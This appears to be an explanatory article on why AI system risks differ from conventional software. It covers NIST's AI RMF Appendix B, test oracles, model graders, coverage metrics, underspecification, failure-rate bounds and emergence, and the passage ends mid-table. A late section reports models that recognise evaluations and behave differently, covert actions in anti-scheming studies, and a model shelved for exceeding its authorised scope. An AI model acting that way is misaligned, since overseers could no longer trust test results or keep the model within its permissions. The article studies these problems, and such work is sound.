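# Why the risks of AI systems differ from those of conventional software

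## What do conventional software risk methods take for granted?

Software risk management means finding out how a computer program could do harm, judging how likely and how serious that harm is, and reducing it. Its usual methods, such as written requirements, code review, testing and bug tracking, were developed for conventional software, meaning programs whose behaviour follows from instructions that people wrote and can read. Most of today's AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function whose numerical settings (its weights) are fitted to data by a training process. The AI system consists of the model and the ordinary code, data stores, tools and people around it.

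The best-known official statement of how the risks of AI systems differ from those of conventional software is an appendix to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It was published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that issues standards and voluntary guidance. The appendix's list of differences is easier to understand if you know what conventional methods rely on, which a very small program can show.

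### One small program, from requirement to repair

Conventional software risk methods assume that someone has specified how the program should behave, and all the later steps depend on that specification. Suppose a public library wants a program to calculate late fees. Staff write down that the fee is 25 cents for each day late, up to a maximum of 10 dollars, with no fee for borrowers aged 65 or over. This is a specification, a statement of what the program must and must not do that is precise enough to check against. Anyone can use it to work out the right fee by hand for any borrower and any number of days, so a tester always has a test oracle, which is a means of telling whether an output is correct.

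A programmer turns a requirement into code that includes the line "if age > 65, fee = 0", and a colleague reviews the code before release. Such a review makes sense only if people can read the code and work out from it what the program will do in cases nobody has run.

Testers then try a few cases. A 30-year-old should pay 1 dollar for being four days late and 10 dollars for being a hundred days late, and a 70-year-old should pay nothing. The program passes and the library releases it. The testing took an afternoon and the program will run for years, so the library is also assuming that the program will keep giving the same results for the same cases as long as nobody changes the code.

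A borrower aged exactly 65 complains that the library has charged her. Her bug report gives her age and the number of days. The programmer enters the same two numbers and gets the same wrong fee. Finding the cause would be far harder if nobody could reproduce the failure. The programmer soon sees that the line checks for "greater than 65" where the requirement is "65 or over", and adds an equals sign to fix it.

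The testers now write a regression test (age 65, four days late, fee zero), which they will rerun at every later update to check that the old error has not come back. They also rerun the earlier tests. They assume that a fix stays local, so they do not recheck every possible fee. The change touches one comparison, and anyone reading the code can see that the daily rate and the 10-dollar limit do not depend on it.

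### Fault, failure, hazard and risk

The wrong symbol in the library's program is a fault, a defect in the system. The wrongful charge is a failure, which means the system does not do what its users require. The fault was there from the first day, but it caused a failure only when a 65-year-old returned a book late. Some faults remain in programs for years without causing a failure.

This failure is also systematic, meaning that it follows from the design and recurs whenever its conditions recur. Every 65-year-old who is late pays. Parts that wear out, such as hard disks, fail at unpredictable times, so engineers count how many in a large batch fail each year. Programs do not wear out, and the likelihood of a systematic failure depends on how often its triggering conditions come up.

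A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. If the library's wrong comparison were in a hospital program that reduces drug doses for patients aged 65 or over, the fault would be the same size, but the hazard would be an overdose. Under the definition NIST uses, the risk of a harmful event depends on how likely the event is and how great the harm would be.

The cost of the library's fault is easy to estimate because the code shows exactly which inputs trigger it. If borrowers return 12,000 items late each year, one in a hundred of these comes from someone aged exactly 65, and the average wrongful charge is 2 dollars, then the fault costs borrowers about 240 dollars a year.

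### How a trained model comes by its behaviour

The library also receives letters asking it to waive a fee, and it would like a program to sort them. Nobody can write the rule for this program, because a good reason might be a stay in hospital, a burst pipe, a stolen bag or any number of other things that a clerk would recognise. But the library has 20,000 old letters, each with a clerk's decision, and a developer can use them to train a model.

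Training goes roughly as follows. Software turns each letter into numbers. The model combines these numbers with its weights and produces a score between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimate of the chance that the clerk waived the fee. A formula called the loss measures how far the score lies from what the clerk actually decided. The training program then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and it shifts the weight a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

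new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss changes with the weight)

The simplest case has a single weight, *w*, which applies when the word "hospital" appears in a letter. The score for such a letter is 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*)), so if *w* starts at 0, the score is 0.5. If the clerk waived the fee, the target is 1. With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, the loss changes with *w* at a rate equal to the score minus the target, here −0.5. A step size of 0.1 therefore moves the weight from 0 to 0.05, and the score for the next hospital letter rises to about 0.51. After many passes through all the letters, the weight settles near a value that further steps barely change. Large models adjust billions of weights at once in the same way.

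Nobody in this process decides how the word "hospital" should affect the result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) writes in guidance on data security that models "learn their decision logic from data", and concludes that an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic.

Once training ends, developers usually freeze the weights and run the model on new letters, a step called inference. Ordinary code then acts on the result, for instance by granting a waiver whenever the score exceeds 0.8. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, uses inference to produce text. Given the text so far, it scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Few organisations train a language model from scratch. They take a pre-trained one, which another company has already fitted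 to a very large body of general text, and adapt it to their own purpose.

### The same steps with a model in the middle

The waiver model does have something like a requirement, because its loss is defined exactly. But the loss measures agreement with old decisions, including those that clerks made on bad days or out of prejudice. Nobody has specified the right answer for a letter unlike any of the past letters, and two experienced clerks may disagree about it, so the tester no longer has a dependable oracle, or way to tell whether an output is correct.

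Code review reveals less about an AI system than about conventional software. The code that trains and runs the model is ordinary software, often quite short, and a reviewer can catch ordinary mistakes in it. But the model's behaviour comes from its weights, and reading several million numbers does not tell a person why one letter scored 0.3 and another 0.9. The EU's data protection supervisor lists an "uninterpretable or unexplainable AI system" as Risk 1 in its guidance on managing AI risks (EDPS, 2025).

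How easily an investigator can reproduce a failure depends on the kind of system. If its weights are frozen, the waiver model should give the same letter the same score, so a problem reported in a complaint is roughly as easy to reproduce as the one with the late fee. But a chatbot that picks its words partly by chance may answer properly when the investigator repeats the request that went wrong.

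Repairing an AI model can change more than the behaviour at fault. Suppose the model turns down a man who wrote from a hospice. Developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can add similar letters to the training data and retrain the model, but this changes weights that also affect the scores of other letters, so a letter scored correctly last month may now be scored wrongly. Security work has the same problem. *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), contrasts conventional hacking vulnerabilities, which people routinely catalogue, rate by severity and patch, with weaknesses in machine learning, which can be inherent in how the model learned its task. The one local fix left to developers is to put a conventional rule in front of the model that sends every letter mentioning a hospice to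 a person.

Unchanged code still behaves the same in a narrow sense, since the same weights give the same letter the same score a year later. But it no longer follows that the model will do its job as well as it did in the tests. If the library starts lending laptops, it will begin to receive letters about theft and cracked screens, and the model's accuracy on letters about books is a poor guide to how well it will handle them. The late-fee program doesn't have this weakness as long as the fee rules stay the same, because those rules cover every age and every number of days.

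The simple calculation about the 65-year-olds therefore doesn't work for the waiver model. Many of the model's failures are also systematic, meaning it will get the same letter wrong every time, but nobody can list which letters those are. An assessor has to estimate the failure rate from a sample, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the sample resembles future letters.

These contrasts are matters of degree, and large conventional programs break the same assumptions often enough to give sceptics a serious objection.

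### NIST's fourteen differences

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023 after a request for information, several public drafts and a series of workshops, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Organisations use it voluntarily. Appendix B, "How AI Risks Differ from Traditional Software Risks", mainly lists fourteen risks that NIST calls "new or increased" compared with traditional software. The appendix refers to drift and emergent properties. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relationship it learned, that alters its performance. Emergent properties are features of the whole system that nobody designed in or predicted from its parts or training.

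NIST lists the fourteen without grouping them. Thirteen fit fairly naturally under five headings, each related to one or more of the assumptions behind the late-fee program.

| Heading | What NIST lists | Assumption that weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The data may not properly represent the context or intended use, and a true answer to check against may not exist. Systems depend on training data, in greater volume and complexity. Pulling more data together raises privacy risk. | Someone has specified the behaviour |
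| Behaviour | Failure modes are harder to predict where large pre-trained models have emergent properties. People cannot predict or detect side effects beyond statistical measures. Pre-trained models can add statistical uncertainty and cause problems with bias, scientific validity and reproducibility. | Someone has specified the behaviour; testers can trigger a failure again |
| Change over time | Changes during training, intended or not, may fundamentally alter performance. Datasets may go stale or lose touch with their original context. Drift may mean more frequent maintenance. | Unchanged code behaves the same; a fix stays local |
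| Opacity | Systems may hold billions or trillions of decision points inside more traditional software. Opacity increases, and so do concerns about reproducibility. | People can read the code; testers can trigger a failure again |
| Testing | Testing standards are underdeveloped, and developers cannot document their practice to the usual engineering standard except in the simplest cases. Regular testing is difficult, and so is deciding what to test. | Someone has specified the behaviour; people can read the code |

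The remaining item is the amount of computing needed to develop AI systems and its effect on the environment. This may be a real harm, but it is unrelated to how a system fails.

NIST asserts these differences in its list but does not measure them. It gives no failure rates for AI systems or conventional ones, cites no experiment for any of the fourteen items, and does not separate new risks from those that are merely larger. Its executive summary cites Appendix B in calling the risks of AI systems "in many ways unique." This slightly overstates what the appendix supports, since a risk that has only increased is not unique.

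The items also differ in kind. Dependence on training data is built into the technology, but underdeveloped testing standards reflected the state of the engineering profession in January 2023, and better standards could remove that item without any change in how models work. The list is also dated in that none of its fourteen items concerns agents, which are language models that act over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.

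Elsewhere in the framework, NIST notes that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use, and that a company deploying someone else's model may not know which risk measures the developer used. It also cautions that failure to measure a risk properly does not mean that the risk is high or that it is low.

NIST consulted a good deal with experts on the appendix. Researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley, commenting on the second draft, agreed with NIST's statements there and gave emergent properties as an example of what needs special treatment. But Stanford HAI reported in December 2021 that Andrew Grotto, a former White House director of cybersecurity policy, and two co-authors at Johns Hopkins University had asked NIST to adopt a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend those of other technology until someone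 proves otherwise. They accepted that AI would bring some new problems, and wanted the work to begin with the gaps in existing frameworks. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* similarly bases good AI risk management on principles shared with good software development.

Both camps can accept most of the fourteen items. They disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and a list without measurements cannot resolve the disagreement.

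### The revision under way in 2026

According to an August 2026 notice on NIST's resource site, a revised version of its AI risk management framework is "in progress". The notice also mentions that the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In February 2026, the American Bankers Association and eight other bodies wrote to the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, that they expected "targeted modifications" and wanted the core structure left alone (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, 2026).

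No new text seems to have appeared by early December 2026. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework and an April 2026 concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. The page's title follows the Trump administration's practice of calling AI "super intelligence". Under the 2023 document's numbering rules, a minor revision would become version 1.1 and a major one 2.0.

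If the changes stay within what the Action Plan called for, most of Appendix B should remain. The item on computing costs and the environment seems most likely to be changed or removed, and the wording about harmful bias may also change. The request does not cover drift, opacity, emergent properties or the difficulty of testing.

NIST drew the same contrast more recently in Internal Report 8621, announced in November 2026. The report covers a workshop held the previous May on what organisations should do when an AI system is attacked, malfunctions or takes actions that nobody intended. More than 400 people attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) notice. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the report warns that response routines built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants pointed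 out that a technically secure system can still do harm through a wrong output or an unsafe decision, and that agents may fail faster than human responders can react. NIST now plans to update its main incident-response guide and is considering a separate part for misuse and malfunction. Like Appendix B, the report records practitioners' views and does not measure how often the old routines fail.

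## Why can tests not settle how a learned system will behave?

Incident routines like those in NIST's workshop report exist because testing misses some failures. A tester who had tried the boundary ages and read the code of the library's late-fee program could have nearly ruled out failures. A tester who ran the same number of cases on a trained model would learn how it handled those cases, but much less about how it would handle others.

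Traditional testing assumes that the same input always gives the same output and that testers have a well-defined oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. Machine learning breaks both assumptions, according to *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026). The lack of an oracle is the more basic problem, because without one a tester cannot count failures.

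### Recognising a wrong answer

If a tax authority charges 20% on income above 12,000 dollars, the tax on 30,000 dollars is 3,600 dollars, and any other answer is wrong. If the same authority wants a model to summarise letters of complaint, hundreds of different summaries of one letter could be acceptable. A good summary is short and accurate and contains whatever matters, but officials may disagree about what that is. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a problem in which the expected output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain.

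Writing a stricter standard helps up to a point. For an assistant in clinical research software, Zhou counts an output as a factual error if it contradicts authoritative sources or omits critical facts that a competent expert would consider necessary. A tester can check for contradictions by comparing the output with a document, but an expert still has to judge whether a necessary fact is missing.

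Experts work slowly, and developers often have few of their past judgements to use. The library had 20,000 letters with clerks' decisions and could set some aside for testing. But Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that a team using a pre-trained model no longer needs to collect labelled examples for training, so it usually has none for testing.

Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, gets around part of this. The tester specifies how two outputs should relate to each other, without specifying either one. Someone who cannot calculate a tax bill still knows that it shouldn't fall when income rises and everything else stays the same. In symbols, a metamorphic relation is a rule of the form

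if R_in(x₁, x₂) holds, then R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)) must hold

where f is the system, x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, and R_in and R_out are the relations the tester has chosen. For the waiver model, x₂ might be the same letter with a different surname, and R_out would require the same score. Once written, the rule applies to any number of letters, and nobody has to label them.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest trial of this on language models, in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 such relations from earlier research, put 36 of them into a testing tool, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. In one case, GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" at first, but answered that the sentence did follow when the input was paraphrased. At least one of those answers must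 be wrong, and the tester can know this without knowing which.

On average, 18% of the tests broke their relation. But when the researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand, only about 60% were real errors. Some paraphrases had changed the meaning, and some pairs of outputs differed although both were acceptable. The three models are old, and current ones may well break fewer relations, but better models will not eliminate the false alarms, because they come from the ambiguity of language. A model also passes if it gives the same wrong answer to both versions, whatever the threshold. Labelled tests found more faults overall, though metamorphic tests identified 11% of failures that the labelled ones missed.

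### Using one model to grade another

Many developers now replace the human reader with a second model. This model grader, often called an "LLM (large language model) judge" in the literature, receives an output and some criteria and returns a score or verdict. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong graders agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat.

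Graders can do better than that in favourable conditions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader matched human raters on 88.3% of answers about statutes. It rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. In a safety test, wrongly rejecting an answer is the better kind of mistake. But every question came with an official answer, so the grader already had an oracle and was comparing texts against it.

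Model graders agree less with people as the criteria become looser. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, agreement was highest on structured criteria and lowest on presentation and form. One grader, GPT-5.4-mini, passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert when grading solutions written by people, but failed on solutions written by models, the kind it would grade when testing an AI system.

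A grader's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which studied agents on a benchmark called tau2-bench, a grader agreed with its own earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's built-in scoring only 56.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The built-in scoring may have its own mistakes, so the gap doesn't prove which of the two was wrong, but a developer who checked only the grader's consistency would have missed the disagreement. Graders also react to irrelevant details, such as the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models it examined, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places, while a much smaller model changed 32%.

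Adding more graders helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the errors of ten graders and found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two. By the usual formula, *k* correlated observations are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation) independent ones, so ten graders in agreement provide about as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent graders. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, an apparently significant difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for shared errors. They recommend calibrating the graders on a small set of trusted examples, so people still have to supply an oracle for some cases.

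### Coverage without requirements behind it

Even a tester with a perfect oracle has to decide when to stop. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run, gives programmers a partial answer. Full coverage does not rule out faults. The library's first three tests ran every line of the late-fee program but missed the fault at age 65. Coverage is useful for finding lines that no test has run, since the tests provide no evidence about them.

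For a model this measure is close to worthless. Every letter to the library passes through the same short stretch of code, so a handful of letters covers nearly all of it. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a unit in the network that combines its inputs using its weights and passes on the result, and the measure is

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

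The full standard test set of 10,000 images reached coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks that read handwritten digits, which left room for improvement. Researchers soon proposed finer versions of this measure. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied 100 image classifiers using eight measures of test coverage, and found that raising coverage did not help make the networks more robust. They trained 25 of the classifiers, then attacked each with three methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly on purpose to cause a mistake. They retrained on these examples to obtain the other 75. The classifiers were for two small, simple image collections, so the result alone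 could not rule out the hope that networks with higher coverage in testing would be more dependable.

It has held up elsewhere, though. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier work by Yan and colleagues on four datasets and nine models. They retrained models on either test inputs that raised coverage or test inputs that left it unchanged, and found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting models. Searching for inputs that raise coverage also exposed fewer failures than a method that ignores coverage and uses the model's weights to calculate which small change to an image will increase the loss. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes experiments on unaltered images that found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its images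 the network got wrong.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to language models, testing seven coverage measures on five models and four tasks. Inputs that made the models fail raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise added. Coverage seems to rise because an input is new, whether or not the model fails on it. Using coverage to guide the search for failures increased the yield only slightly, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. The measures were better at telling varied test sets from monotonous ones, tracking one kind of variety in 26 of 33 configurations and another in 30.

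A tester can use neuron coverage to notice that all the test letters are about burst pipes, but not to tell when they have tested enough. This is probably because a line of code usually exists to meet some requirement, so a line that never runs points to an untested requirement, whereas training doesn't tie any particular neuron to a requirement.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Model developers therefore rely mostly on a held-out test set, a random part of the data that they keep out of training. The score on this set estimates how well the model will do on more data of the same kind. It doesn't identify which of many possible models training has produced.

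*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the daily rate of transmission and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. If cases grow at 0.2 a day, early data cannot distinguish β = 0.4 with *D* = 5 from β = 0.3 with *D* = 10. Yet the standard equations put the peak at about 15% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 30% in the second. A fitting program will return one of these answers, depending on its starting values. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

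In their main experiment, the researchers, mostly at Google, looked for this in large networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 with the same code and data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They also made 30 versions of a larger pre-trained model, BiT, varying only the seed and the starting weights in the last stage of training. Then they tested every copy of both models on the usual held-out images and on harder ones, including distorted pictures and ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings.

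| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual held-out set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The fall in average accuracy is a familiar problem that comes from testing on data unlike the training data. The figures in brackets show underspecification. The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same scores on the usual images, but their scores were about 24 times as spread out on pixelated ones. A copy's score on the usual images did not reliably predict its score on the distorted ones. Any two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to 16% of the usual images and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

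The effect varies considerably, as the small spread for brightness shows, and some of the paper's medical evidence is weak. Ten versions of a model for detecting eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the usual photographs, and this was unlikely to be due to chance. Ten versions of a skin-disease model seemed to differ by patients' skin type, but sampling noise could explain the differences for most skin types.

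The language results are harder to dismiss. The team made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, and tested how well they identified whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the versions differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes linking professions to genders. The correlation between their answers and American employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An employer choosing between two of these models by accuracy could not have told whether one was much more prone to stereotyping.

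Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) later studied what this means for individuals. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, they trained 1,500 medical imaging models, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design. The models in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could not distinguish the models within a group by accuracy, with two exceptions. For blood cell images, the diagnosis in 1.2% of cases depended on which of the 50 models was used. For breast ultrasound, with a different network design, the share was 50%.

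More encouragingly, these researchers also found that where a larger network was more accurate, its copies disagreed less. Letting several models vote, with a doctor deciding whenever they split, made the results more accurate and more stable. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that larger language models trained from different seeds grow more alike again late in training, while small ones never do. The convergence was strongest for common words and weakest for rare words and those that carry most of the content. Scale may therefore reduce the problem without removing it where it matters most. For now, a test result applies only to the set of weights tested, and a developer cannot assume that another run of the same training process would produce a model with the same result.

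### How much a clean set of tests proves

Set all these difficulties aside for a moment. Imagine that a tester has a perfect oracle, a fixed model and a large supply of test cases that she has drawn at random from real use. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, a failure rate that would have made such luck less than 5% likely is hard to believe. The highest believable rate is therefore the one that solves

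(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when there have been no failures.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests don't rule out 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service used a million times a day could have passed every test and still fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million tests without a failure.

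The difficulties described earlier make this bound too optimistic. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests. The tests must also resemble actual use, which is the hardest condition to meet because users make requests that no tester thought of and the data a system receives may change after release. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly argues that an average benchmark score measures a system's capability, while a claim about reliability also needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence that applies to the exact configuration in use.

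The same arithmetic applies to conventional software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, used this kind of reasoning in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Civil aviation has long aimed for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

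Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how the time between failures grows as programmers repair faults, but a trend among frequent failures is poor evidence about extremely rare ones. Another was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by vote. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but confirming that they do would itself require an impossible amount of testing. The ten graders, whose errors were correlated, are a recent example of the same problem.

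For failure rates that low, their result limits the testing of conventional and learned software alike. But aviation authorities never relied on testing alone. They approve flight software largely based on how its makers developed it, including whether they traced each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For small and critical programs, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. Both methods require a specification and readable code, so they mostly can't be used on a large language model. AI developers therefore have to rely more on testing, even though it was never sufficient by itself.

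### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures too rare to show up in testing. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, researchers can estimate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful answer even if it has never done so. A question with a 1-in-100,000 chance of drawing out dangerous instructions would look safe in any ordinary test that only counts passes and failures, but researchers can use the model's probabilities to estimate the risk.

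The team calculated this probability for each question in a sample and measured how the highest values rose as the sample grew. The rise was regular enough to extrapolate with the mathematics of extreme values, which hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as the team had tested, and they covered behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry.

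This method improves on the rule of three, but researchers must name the harmful behaviour beforehand, so it cannot cover failures that nobody has imagined. It also assumes that future questions will come from the same source as the sample, and a determined attacker's questions will not.

Pan and colleagues discuss accelerated testing, a different approach that engineers have long used for hardware. A manufacturer runs a component hotter than normal so that it fails in weeks, then uses a known law relating heat to wear to calculate how long it would last under normal conditions. Testers can also stress an AI system with distorted, hostile or erroneous inputs. It will fail more often, which makes this a good way to discover how it fails. But estimating its failure rate in everyday use from these results would require a comparable law relating stress to failure, and no such law is established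 for language models.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these estimates depend on a system behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. Conventional software can be written to behave differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software switched on the full emissions controls when it detected a laboratory test. But engineers had written that rule, and investigators could find it in the code. Language models can acquire a similar tendency without anyone programming it. In what researchers call evaluation awareness, a model picks up signs that a situation is a test, and its behaviour may change as a result.

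Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes write that the scenario looks like a test. This is the usual evidence that models recognise tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert action in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

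The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement. The models' written reasoning often mentioned being in an evaluation, and covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it did not. The 0.4% figure therefore describes o3 in those tests, and how far it carries over to ordinary use is unknown.

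Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that month. According to its system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model), the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that seemed to represent this awareness, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though it generally stayed at or below the level of earlier models. By February 2026 the problem was affecting outside assessments. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research saw no flagrant misconduct in preliminary tests, but the model showed so much evaluation awareness that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

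These percentages are based only on what a model writes, so they are at best a rough guide to how often awareness of a test affects behaviour. A model may mention a test and behave as it otherwise would, or respond to signs of a test that it never mentions. Even a modest effect is a serious problem for the rule of three. Running ten times as many tests shrinks the bound tenfold, but if the model behaves differently in tests, the bound applies only to its behaviour there.

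### A release that tests stopped

Tests can still change what a company does. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

This case was in some ways favourable for testing. It is much easier to specify whether an agent has gone beyond what its users authorised than whether a summary is good, and testers can often check by reading a log of the agent's actions. OpenAI also did not need to estimate a tiny failure rate, because a few clear violations are enough to show that a model sometimes oversteps its limits. Proving that it almost never does could take millions of tests.

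If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the violations OpenAI saw probably understate what users would have met. If the same tests had found no violations, that possibility would have been a reason not to release the model on the basis of those results.

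## Where does unexpected behaviour in operation come from?

No one at OpenAI programmed GPT-6.1 Astra to exceed its authorised scope. Researchers often call unprogrammed behaviour in AI systems emergent, but they use the word for at least three different things. A large model may have an ability that smaller models of the same kind lacked. A model may learn something in training that its developers did not intend. And some behaviour arises only when a model works with tools, users or other models.

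"Emergence" has a stricter meaning in the study of complex systems than in most AI research. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) applies the term to systems of many parts whose higher-level properties people can describe with a few variables instead of all the underlying detail. For example, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity without tracking individual molecules. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the looser idea that emergence occurs when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". In discussions of risk, the word often means only that the behaviour surprised people. Whether it surprised them depends on what they had measured, and someone with better data might have predicted it.

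### Abilities that appear as models grow

Developers can predict a larger language model's loss on next-token prediction quite well. The loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computing power. These regularities, called scaling laws, have held as computing power grew more than ten-million-fold.

Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which performance did not follow such a smooth curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, when the score rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

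Experts misjudged at least one of these cases. GPT-3 with 175 billion weights did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later scored above chance without the redesign they had proposed.

An ability does not always appear at the same model size. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights scored above chance on 14 tasks where two larger models had not, possibly because Google had trained it on better data. An assessor therefore cannot treat a small model as safe merely because an older model of the same size lacked a dangerous ability.

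Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model must add two numbers, the answer has ten digits, and the model produces one digit per token. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, and mistakes in different digits are independent, then

chance that the whole answer is right = *p*^10

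The table applies this to six imaginary models, each larger than the one before.

| Model | Digits right | Average number of wrong digits in ten | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| F | 98% | 0.2 | 81.7% |

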